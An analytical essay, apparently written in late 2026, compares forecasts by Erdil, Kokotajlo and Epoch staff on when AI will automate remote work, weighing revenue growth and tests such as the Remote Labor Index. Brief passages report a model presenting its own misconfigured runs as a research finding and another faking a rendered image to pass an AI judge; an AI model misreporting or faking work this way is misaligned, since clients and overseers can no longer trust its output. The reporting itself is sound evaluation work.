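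Critics' more important objection was that Erdil's forecast leaves out AIs much faster and smarter than people. In 2025 it was already possible to pay more for an AI that ran over ten times as fast. If there were too few chips to replace every remote worker, companies could use fast AIs where speed was worth the most, and AI research is an obvious candidate. Those AIs would then help build better and cheaper ones. By the time AI did all accounting, it might be far better than any accountant and need much less computing power than Erdil assumed.

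One critic supported this with a thought experiment. If the smartest person alive were only as clever as today's median person, and everyone thought 50 times more slowly, technology would surely advance much more slowly, so faster and smarter minds should speed it up. This doesn't quite follow, because a kitchen with one oven produces far fewer meals if its cooks slow down, but hardly any more if they work 50 times as fast. Still, it would be a coincidence if AI research had just enough people today for extra speed to be useless. The objection therefore seriously weakens the chip calculation, unless a shortage of chips for experiments would hold up even very fast researchers.

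### Why Erdil doubted a software-only singularity

That shortage is one of Erdil's three reasons for thinking a software-only singularity is unlikely. He also thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because it involves much more than writing code and interpreting results. Finally, he thinks many important software advances work only with a large amount of training compute.

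Erdil admits that these arguments "are not very strong". He gives a 10% chance of a software-only singularity within ten years, meaning that algorithms improve ten times as fast as they do now for at least a few months in a row while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He would put that chance at about 50% if the arguments were wrong, which implies about a 20% chance that they are wrong.

Besiroglu gave Patel some historical evidence that progress in AI algorithms depends on computing power. He said that algorithmic progress had sped up at about the time computing power began to grow faster. Most advances came from companies with many chips, and several, including the transformer, were ways of using chips more effectively. But both trends could have other causes, such as more money and more researchers. Patel also pointed out that OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with much less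 compute.

Patel also cited a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers estimated that they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. Erdil objected that one researcher who loses chips can still use discoveries made by others who kept theirs. Nobody had seen the whole industry work with a thirtieth of its compute. He is right that this makes the survey weak evidence, but it also leaves his own view without direct evidence.

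A harder objection for Erdil to answer is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Besiroglu guessed that running a model as good as the original GPT-4 had become about a hundred times cheaper. If the compute needed for training falls similarly, researchers can run many more experiments on the same chips. AI companies also have good reason to automate AI research before accounting, even if the two are equally difficult, because they understand AI research better, have more data on it and would benefit immediately from automating it.

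Erdil expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, and that growth to speed up AI progress. But he thought this would happen only after AI had automated much of the economy, which would then produce more chips, data and factories. He therefore expected the acceleration to come too late to bring full automation much closer. The AI Futures Project expected it to start inside one company, before AI had automated much of the economy.

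### Besiroglu, Barnett and economic growth

Besiroglu agreed with nearly all of this, though his own date was around 2040. Patel's interview with the two men was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), but neither man gave a date 30 years away.

Barnett accepted most of what Erdil said about AI's weaknesses but expected companies to fix them sooner. He told Erdil that people kept proposing tests AI couldn't pass, and that AI then kept passing them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone from doing little better than guessing to beating graduate students within a year. Barnett thought the main ability AI still lacked was keeping track of a long piece of work. Erdil agreed that AI with that ability could easily be worth trillions of dollars a year, but he didn't expect it to produce explosive growth.

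Barnett and Erdil also disagreed about transfer, the use of skills learned on one task to do another. Before language models, Barnett would not have expected so much transfer from reading text to holding a conversation, and he thought further transfer might fill the remaining gaps. Erdil thought reasoning models were mostly good at combining facts they had already learned. But he thought it over 80% likely that about a trillion words of records of AI systems successfully carrying out plans would be enough to train a capable agent. Nobody had that data, and he couldn't say how long it would take to produce.

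Barnett's forecast of 10 to 15 years and Erdil's of 35 were for economic growth above 5% a year, at a time when US growth was a little over 2%. Growth could reach that rate before or after AI fully automated remote work. It could pass 5% while people still did some remote work, if AI did most of it and robots took over in warehouses and factories. AI could also become able to do every remote job years before growth passed 5%, because employers have to adopt it and more than half of US wages go to jobs that people can't do from home. Erdil expected a gap of about five years between AI being able to do all remote work and the faster growth.

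He guessed that economic output in 2030 would be only about 5% lower without AI, which means that AI would add at most around 1 percentage point a year to growth until then.

People can also mistake dates from Epoch's GATE model for forecasts by Epoch's staff. Erdil discussed the model in March 2025 on the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?* GATE simulates an economy in which investment in computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users choose the assumptions, such as how much computation it takes to automate everything. The resulting date depends on those assumptions, which Epoch's staff may not hold.

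### From 40 years to 30

Erdil's forecasts had changed before the essay. When he gave his 40-year median in *AI Timelines*, he thought there was a 50% chance that models based on growing compute captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would have agreed with Cotra's 13 years; otherwise, he saw no clear path to human-level AI and used much longer estimates. He gave a one in three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years.

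In a later comment on the dialogue, Erdil shortened his median to 30 years, mainly because of AI companies' revenue. In 2023 he had imagined that AI companies would each earn around $30 billion a year in ten years' time. By early 2025 he expected OpenAI to earn about $12 billion that year, triple the previous year's revenue, and he no longer found its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible. AI had also improved at mathematics about twice as fast as he had predicted.

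He didn't cut his median by a factor of two or three to match, which would have given 13 to 20 years, because long-context coherence, agency and the ability to carry out plans had improved only about as fast as he expected. The April essay then gave about 20 years without explaining the further drop from 30.

Barnett asked whether Erdil should move all the way to a shorter forecast, since new evidence kept moving him in that direction. Erdil said he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. That was fair after so few revisions, but another revision toward a shorter forecast would make Barnett's question harder to dismiss.

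### What would change the forecast

Erdil and Besiroglu both described evidence that would shorten their forecasts.

| Forecaster, 2025 | Evidence | Effect on the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil | Clear and rapid improvement on a test of agency that he trusts | Would help convince him |
| Erdil | AI suddenly becoming competent at Pokémon games, especially ones it has no guide to | A bigger change than revenue growth would cause |
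| Erdil | AI industry revenue at least doubling every year for eight years | Would surprise him |
| Besiroglu | AI finishing a newly released video game that it knows nothing about | Substantial |
| Besiroglu | OpenAI earning about $500 billion a year | Large |

Besiroglu said that $100 billion of revenue for OpenAI would not change his mind much, since he already gave it about a 40% chance. Erdil thought AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, so seeing it do so would not change his mind much either.

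The games are good tests because they are specific and check for the skill both men thought was missing. Erdil had said something similar in 2023: he would probably move a long way towards the shorter forecasts if an AI trained on other kinds of game could play a first-person shooter decently after about an hour of practice. The condition about agency is less useful because Erdil didn't name a test he would trust. METR's time horizons already showed rapid improvement, but he considered the tasks too artificial.

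In a comment on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo proposed a test based on real work. He has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code, and he wanted to know when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need. He thought this would probably happen within four years. By his account, Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15, and they had agreed that Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.

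## How far the Epoch-affiliated forecasts had moved by late 2026

Erdil again moved his forecast earlier. In April 2025, he expected the full automation of remote work around 2045. In the conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040.

### From 2045 to 2040

The change was at least five years and may have been more. When Patel summarised the conversation, he called the milestone "full automation", without limiting it to remote work. If it includes jobs such as nursing and farming, it is harder to reach than the 2025 milestone, and Erdil's date for remote work alone would be earlier than 2040. His date for AI being able to do all remote work would also be earlier if he meant the year when employers have replaced everyone, since AI must be able to do the work before that.

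| Date of forecast | Milestone | Erdil's median wait | Approximate year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote | 40 years | 2063 |
| Early 2025 | The same | 30 years | 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 20 years | 2045 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | 13 to 14 years | 2040 |

Erdil's move from 2045 to 2040 cut fewer years than any earlier revision, but it was not the smallest cut in proportion. If he had kept to 2045, about 18 of the original 20 years would have remained in November 2026, so the five-year cut shortened the remaining wait by about a quarter. The earlier move from 40 years to 30 was also a cut of a quarter.

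All three revisions were to earlier dates, which again raises Barnett's question of whether Erdil should move all the way at once. A forecaster equally likely to move earlier or later would make three earlier revisions in a row one time in eight, so the run is only weak evidence of a bias. But if Erdil expects his next revision to be earlier too, he should make some of it now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks how well-known forecasters have changed their dates, gives the same advice to anyone who can guess which way they will move next.

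### Higher odds for the next three years

Erdil's view of the near future changed more than his median did. In April 2025 he gave a software-only singularity a 10% chance within ten years. He later told Kokotajlo that it was perhaps 10 to 20% likely within three years. Even if half of the earlier 10% fell in the first three years, his three-year estimate is now two to four times as high.

Erdil's definitions differ a little, but the newer one seems no easier to meet. In 2025 he meant algorithms improving ten times as fast as they did then, for at least a few months. In 2026 his example was ten years of progress in six months, which is twenty times as fast.

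Patel's summary makes Erdil sound slightly more bullish than he did in the conversation. It gives "around 20%" for an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is only about two years away, and for AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20% over three years. A 20% chance over two years implies roughly twice the yearly risk of a 15% chance, the midpoint of his range, over three.

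Erdil's two figures also imply how he spreads his probability over time. If he thinks full automation could happen before the end of 2029 only through a software-only singularity, his 2040 median requires another 30 to 40 percentage points between then and 2040, or about 3 to 4 points a year. If the singularity has a 10% chance, each year before 2030 is about as likely as each year from 2030 to 2040. If it has a 20% chance, each year before 2030 is more than twice as likely. His 2040 median therefore does not mean that little will happen for a decade.

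### Whether research can keep accelerating on the same chips

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity. Almost everyone agrees that better AI helps to build still better AI, but Erdil doubts that this feedback loop can continue "for many orders of magnitude" if companies have a fixed pool of chips and, apart from data that AI generates, a roughly fixed amount of data.

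If algorithms normally become three times as efficient every year, the loop would have to make them about 59,000 times as efficient to deliver ten years of progress. A loop that stopped after a tenfold gain would give companies about two years of progress. That would be a big event for the industry, but it might not be enough to automate every remote job.

In a conversation published three weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, Erdil said the evidence was not sufficient for high confidence in a loop that strong. The report supports the early part of the loop much better than the later part. Nobody has yet run AI research without people, so neither man can point to a case where the loop continued or stopped.

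Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029. He then expects progress to accelerate, more likely than not by a lot. Finally, he expects today's weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience. One weakness he named was data inefficiency, meaning that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing.

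For his overall probability to exceed 50%, Kokotajlo needs to be fairly confident that the first two steps will both happen. An 80% chance of automated research by late 2029 and a 65% chance of a large acceleration after it would give 52%. If the first chance were only 60%, the second would have to be above 83%. Patel summarizes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, but at the start of the conversation Kokotajlo gave slightly better than even odds only to the automation of AI research that year.

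The third step matters most for remote work. There are few records of how a good accountant calms a frightened client, and Erdil treats such data as part of the fixed stock. If automated research produced an AI that could learn the job as a new employee does, by watching and trying for a few months, the missing records would hardly matter. Kokotajlo's expectation is reasonable, since people are proof that such learning is possible. But it depends on whether the research needed to build such an AI can be done with the chips and data already available, which Erdil disputes.

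Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two men agreed. They did not consider 20% and 50% hugely different, and both thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be needed.

These forecasters disagree only mildly about the odds of a software-only singularity, yet their medians are more than a decade apart. Medians can exaggerate this kind of disagreement because a median jumps once the probability of the fast route passes one half. Suppose two forecasters both think that, without a software-only singularity, full automation will take until the 2040s. If one gives the singularity a 55% chance within three years, that forecaster's median falls within three years. If the other gives it a 15% chance, that forecaster's median is only slightly earlier than it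 would be if the singularity were impossible.

Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what to do. Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless someone substantially slowed the AI companies, although he corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead by then. They also disagreed about how well much more powerful AI would treat people, and how reassuring it was that current AI mostly seemed nice.

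### Erdil's predictions for 2027

For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. He also predicts AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

The first prediction is striking because Erdil and Besiroglu had both said in April 2025 that they would shorten their forecasts if AI succeeded at unfamiliar video games. Steam sells tens of thousands of games, many of them obscure or new, so an AI that could beat any of them would often have to play without a guide.

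In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had gone in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The game is a favourable case for a language model because it is turn-based and players can describe every move in words. An AI that could beat any game on Steam would also need quick reactions and an understanding of moving images.

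If Erdil is right, AI will make considerable progress by the end of 2027 on all three abilities that he and Besiroglu had named as missing: pursuing goals without being told each step, staying coherent for dozens of hours, and making sense of pictures and sound. A long game requires all three. Besiroglu's count of past breakthroughs had suggested that they would take until about 2034.

There are two ways to reconcile this with a median of 2040. One is that AIs lack more abilities than those three, as Erdil already suspected in 2025. The other is that games test the three abilities in an easy form, because it is clear when the player has won and an AI can play thousands of times. An accountant who loses a client cannot go back a month and send a different letter. If this second explanation is right, games were a worse test of agency than Erdil and Besiroglu thought.

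f games are that much easier than jobs, though, they were never as good a test of agency as Erdil and Besiroglu thought.

Erdil's forecast would move more if AI failed at something he expects it to do than if it succeeded. Suppose he gives AI a 70% chance of beating any Steam game by the end of 2027, and thinks full automation by 2035 is 45% likely if that happens and 25% likely if it doesn't. His overall chance of full automation by 2035 is then 39%. A success would raise it by 6 percentage points, while a failure would lower it by 14. His 2040 figure therefore probably already accounts for much of the evidence he once said would change his mind.

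The laundry prediction is less relevant to remote work, which needs no robots. It does count against using Moravec's paradox to forecast AI progress, since the paradox implies that movement and perception should be among the last skills AI masters. But folding laundry is only a small part of physical work, and a robot that folds shirts on a clear table might be useless in a stranger's house.

### Sevilla and Edelman on AI by 2040

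Erdil's dates were never typical of Epoch. In the second half of 2025, Epoch AI recorded a podcast about the following 15 years in which Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, estimated when AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person. The speaker who asked most of the questions gave 2034 as the most likely year, and the other gave 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The questioner seems to be Sevilla, which would make 2034 his estimate and 2035 Edelman's.

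Both dates are about ten years earlier than the one Erdil gave in April 2025, although a milestone that includes cost is somewhat harder to reach. They are a few years earlier than the one he gave in November 2026. Both forecasts were made in 2025, so they don't show whether Sevilla or Edelman changed their minds in 2026.

Sevilla called his own method "very crude". He expected the largest training run at the end of the decade to use about 10^29 operations, a thousand times as many as the largest runs of 2025. He compared this with the roughly 10,000-fold gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought the resulting AI would write all code and help solve famous problems in mathematics or physics, but would still lack some skills that evolution had optimised in people, such as fine motor control, strategic awareness and coherence. Those skills might require another hundredfold increase in training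 operations, which he expected by about 2034.

The date depends on how quickly companies can achieve the total increase of 100,000-fold. Edelman pointed out that part of the recent growth of about fivefold a year came from longer training runs, which could not lengthen indefinitely. Without that contribution, she estimated growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year. At those rates, a 100,000-fold increase from 2025 would take until 2036 to 2038. Edelman also noted that companies could go faster for a while by using more of their chips for a single training run, but Sevilla's date leaves little room for the slowdown that they both expected.

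They also thought AI that could do all cognitive tasks might make the economy grow by 10% a year for a few years. Epoch had estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks that can be done remotely. Sevilla's rule of thumb was that automating 1% of all tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. Raising growth from 2% to 10% would therefore mean automating 8% of tasks a year, and the remote tasks would run out in less than four years. If companies took a decade to automate them, the same rule would give growth of only about 5%.

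Sevilla thought growth of 30% a year would also require robots, which take time to build. Edelman was less sure that the need for robots would delay such growth for long, because AI could run a huge number of experiments at once to make them cheaper. She was also less sure of the rule of thumb and thought AI might have to automate many more tasks before growth rose much. They expected economists to find 10% growth by 2035 absurdly high and AI researchers to find it absurdly low.

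One of them, apparently Edelman, said she would not be very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. A proof made with AI came about a year later, in November 2026. This suggests that AI is progressing faster than they assumed, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence for a date before 2034, because they already expected mathematics to come first and other cognitive tasks to cause the delay.

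### What Epoch's staff wrote in 2026

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), by Epoch AI researchers Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho, is its staff's clearest statement that year on the feedback loop, but it gives no date. It divides a common prediction into two parts. The first is that AI will rapidly become far better than human experts once it has automated AI research. The second is that such AI will then build things like molecular nanotechnology within a few years.

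Denain and Ho considered the first part "actually quite plausible", or at least did not think the bottlenecks were clearly strong enough to prevent it. They were more doubtful about the second, because hardly anyone had worked out how difficult the technologies would be to build. They suggested choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AI (for example, that a replacement for a remote worker runs on a single H100 chip), and estimating how long the technology would take to build.

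Only the first part matters much for remote work. An accountant's job needs no new factories or physics, so AI that was far better than human experts could presumably do it, even if nanotechnology took another century. Denain and Ho therefore seem closer to Kokotajlo than Erdil was in 2025. But "quite plausible" could mean 60% or 20%, and Erdil might use the same words for his own estimate.

Ho has also made more modest forecasts about his own job. For the February 2026 Epoch AI article on AI taking his job, he chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI because they required long-term planning, creativity or good judgement. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one without help, then estimated when he would be happy to use the results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI failed all of them, but that Ho expected this to change by the end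 of the decade.

That is much sooner than Erdil's 2040, but the two forecasts are compatible. Ho's covers only a handful of his own tasks as a researcher. An AI could do each of them by 2030 and still be unable to do his whole job, let alone all the work that Erdil's forecast covers.

Epoch's staff also questioned the methods behind such dates. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) observes that most AI forecasters extend trends in past data. This works surprisingly well, but the trends usually track things that are easy to measure, which may not show how close AI is to doing AI research. The criticism applies to both METR's time horizons and the revenue trend behind Erdil's original forecast.

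### Besiroglu and Barnett

Erdil's change of date is not evidence that his co-founders changed theirs. In April 2025 Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his timelines were five years or 20% shorter than Erdil's. Applying that difference to Erdil's 2040 date would give 2035 to 2037. But Besiroglu was comparing their views at the time, and his may since have changed by more or less than Erdil's.

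FutureSearch's tracker, which includes Besiroglu and Erdil and runs to April 2026, provides limited evidence. Most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu was an exception. Everyone it follows who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, so if Besiroglu or Erdil changed his in those months, he did too.

The tracker's milestone is also easier to reach than Erdil's. It requires AI to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and the tracker's author admits that this definition only loosely fits what some of the forecasters were predicting.

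It is also unclear whether Barnett's expectations about remote work have changed. In spring 2025 he forecast when economic growth would speed up, and that date could stay the same even if he now expects AI to master remote work sooner.

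## What revenue and tests of real remote work showed

Most of the evidence that moved these forecasts came from software engineering and AI research. AI companies' revenue and tests of how often AI completes paid jobs to a professional standard are better evidence about remote work in general. Revenue grew very fast in 2025 and 2026. AI still failed most of the jobs it was tested on, although its success rate on one test of freelance work rose sixfold in about eight months.

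### Revenue

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI reported about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic reported about $1 billion at the start of 2025, more than $5 billion that August, about $9 billion at the end of the year and more than $30 billion in April 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about fourfold in 2025, from $7 billion to $29 billion. Even the fast path in Erdil's April 2025 essay had NVIDIA's revenue only about doubling each year, and he expected growth to slow from there. But internet companies, his precedent for a slowdown, grew very fast for a decade first, so AI revenue could keep multiplying for a while and still follow their path. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have taken customers from slower rivals, in which case the whole industry grew less than they did.

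Revenue per chip, which had been flat when Erdil wrote, could be a bigger problem for his argument. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the 11 November edition of *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole industry's revenue had quadrupled in 2025 while its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, revenue per chip would have risen about 60%.

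Erdil estimated that the world pays $20 trillion a year for remote work. The table shows how long AI companies' combined annual revenue would take to grow from an assumed $100 billion to $2 trillion, a tenth of Erdil's estimate, and then to the full $20 trillion. The starting figure is a little more than OpenAI and Anthropic would earn together if their 2025 revenue tripled.

| Growth in revenue | Years to $2 trillion | Years to $20 trillion |
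| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x a year | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| 3x a year | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 10x a year | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Neither of the faster rates can last. Erdil's figures imply that the world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. AI revenue would exceed that in just over three years if it grew tenfold a year, and in a little over six if it grew threefold. The supply of chips would probably slow growth sooner. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, revenue per chip must quadruple every year for total revenue to grow tenfold. One company can manage that for a while by raising prices or using more of its chips to serve customers, but the whole industry would find it much harder.

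AI companies would also need new kinds of customers. Patel estimates that information technology makes up about 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding tasks a small fraction of that. One per cent of world output is about $1 trillion, so AI companies could not reach even the $2 trillion threshold by selling only to programmers. Revenue from coding can therefore grow a great deal without showing that AI is close to doing an accountant's job. This limitation matters less for the revenue method that Lifland and colleagues added in August, because they use it only to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

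### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a more direct test in October 2025. The test, known as the RLI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, data analysis, video animation and software development, and took over 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

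An AI agent gets a client's brief and files and must produce the finished work by itself. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. In another, the agent gets only a recorded voiceover and must make a one-minute animated ad for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

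In the first results, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Scale AI, which developed the RLI with the Center for AI Safety, calculated that those six were worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each. The average project in the test was worth about $600, so Manus had succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. Scale AI also found that 45.6% of the failures were too low in quality for a client to accept, and 35.7% included incomplete or unusable files, such as empty folders or videos that stopped early.

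By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| AI agent or model | Automation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Manus, the leader in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Center first published a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, which The Decoder reported in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元 explained that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%, well ahead of every other model's.

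Some of the improvement probably came from a better set-up. The Center gave the newer models a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it before submission. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models. If every project had used the full $150, each successful one would have cost about $950, more than the average price of the human work. The real cost was lower because most projects came in under budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one good result in six.

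Even with those reservations, AI improved quickly. Manus had about one success for every 39 failures, and Fable 5 had one for every 5.3, so the odds of success rose about sevenfold in eight months. If the odds kept rising sevenfold every eight months, the automation rate would be nearly 60% in March 2027 and about 90% in November 2027. That extrapolation is weak because it relies on two data points and the set-up changed between them, and the hardest projects may need abilities that AI still lacks. But stronger models have come out since July, so 15.8% probably understates what AI could do by the end of 2026.

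The RLI results are also a problem for forecasts based on time horizons. METR's measure is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, which is roughly true of coding. On the RLI, AI succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. Models needed only minutes to produce digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A time horizon of a month on coding tasks would therefore be weak evidence of how many other remote jobs AI could do.

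A high RLI score wouldn't settle the question either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI to go along with real usefulness, but point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer with a complete brief can deliver the ring and move on, while the accountant who works from home has to notice that a receipt is missing, decide whether it matters and remember next year that this client always forgets it.

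### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI's tests, which use tasks from its own work, are closer to a staff job. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart summarised, six models tried 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no help from people.

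Epoch graded the work against lists of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the requirements it met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

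A model can do most of a task competently and still produce something useless. While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful employee might also set the limit too low, but would be expected to notice the mistake before writing up the results. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still made a chart too cluttered to read easily.

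On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models had met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to correct themselves. The best result was in data-centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

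Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but their scores were 17 points apart when tested on Epoch's work. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose 17 points within about a month, while that of OpenAI's did not rise. These results suggest that the ECI is a poor guide to which of two leading models would do an employee's work better.

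A model can average 82% without finishing any tasks because finishing a task means meeting all of its requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. To succeed nine times out of ten, it needs a 99% chance on each requirement. The last few percentage points are therefore worth far more to an employer than the first fifty, and a model that gained them could quite suddenly go from failing most tasks to finishing most of them.

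Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing it was sensible, but the average will understate progress if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI masters.

The study is small and covers one employer with demanding standards. Epoch's staff were also judging possible replacements for themselves, which might have made them strict. An ordinary office might accept some of the work that Epoch rejected.

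### Operating a computer through the screen

Remote workers spend much of their day in ordinary software, so an AI doing their work has to be able to see a screen and use a mouse and keyboard, which OSWorld tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 72.6% on the newer version, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. The newer model was almost twice as fast, but it still lost more than a quarter of the marks.

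OpenAI's examples of what Astra can do include updating customer records and filling in a Form 1040, the main US personal tax return. Both tasks are close to the accountant's daily work, but they are the easiest parts of it to specify, and OpenAI chose the examples itself.

Video games test computer use over longer periods. Epoch's test with *Slay the Spire* requires the AI to plan its moves and click on the right things. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win about 85%. The game's sequel came out in 2026, and AI models have much less information about it. At its hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, while top players win about 95%. This result doesn't quite meet Besiroglu's test of a new and unfamiliar game, because much of what a model has learned about the original also applies to the sequel.

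### How high scores, high revenue and failed jobs fit together

The same model can seem almost ready to replace professionals on one test and far from ready on another. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Mercor, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, wrote more tasks of the same kind and kept them private. The table combines the scores from Mercor's *OTS held out GDPval leaderboard* with the two models' results on the RLI.

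| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval, public tasks | 84.5% | 78.6% |
| Mercor's private tasks | 58.9% | 65.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | 8.3% | 15.8% |

Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 on the public tasks but lost on the other two tests. Across the five models Mercor listed, scores were 13 to 27 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, and the model with the lowest public score had the highest private score. This is what one would expect if developers had tuned some models to tasks like the public ones. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, and the company benefits if customers distrust public tests.

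Automated grading can inflate scores further. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that should have come from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and current AI is weak at using that kind of software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated grades may be a reasonable guide to which model is better even when they greatly exaggerate how good it is.

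Revenue can grow quickly despite these failures because customers don't need AI to finish the job. An accountant may pay for software that reconciles a ledger in a minute but gets two entries wrong, since finding the errors is quicker than doing the work by hand. The payment adds to AI revenue, but the ledger would fail a test like the RLI. Hong and colleagues think this may be why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. AI cannot replace a worker who still has to check and repair its output, though it saves that worker some time.

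People also disagree about how much of a job a general AI has to cover. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. The definition resembles the AI Futures Project's TED-AI but sets a lower standard. Epoch's results cover roughly the same generation of models, so an AI can come close to meeting Mollick's definition without being able to complete one of Epoch's tasks.

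### How the two sides can read the results

Apart from revenue, neither side seems to have used this evidence to revise its dates. In August and November, the AI Futures Project relied on time horizons, uplift, revenue and the pace of research at Anthropic, and used no results from the RLI, OSWorld or Epoch's own work. Epoch's November results came out a week after the project's last update, but the RLI had been available for a year. In November, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI research could keep accelerating on the same chips, which none of these tests measures.

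The omission makes more sense for the AI Futures Project than for Erdil. If AI will first automate AI research and then quickly learn everything else, how well it designs rings or bathrooms now hardly matters. On this view, Fable 5 could fail 84% of freelance projects in July 2026 and a successor could still do all remote work two years later. Kokotajlo could also point out that AI improved quickly on the RLI without a software-only singularity. But his forecast is hard to test in advance on ordinary work, because AI could remain poor at most jobs until shortly before it can do all of them.

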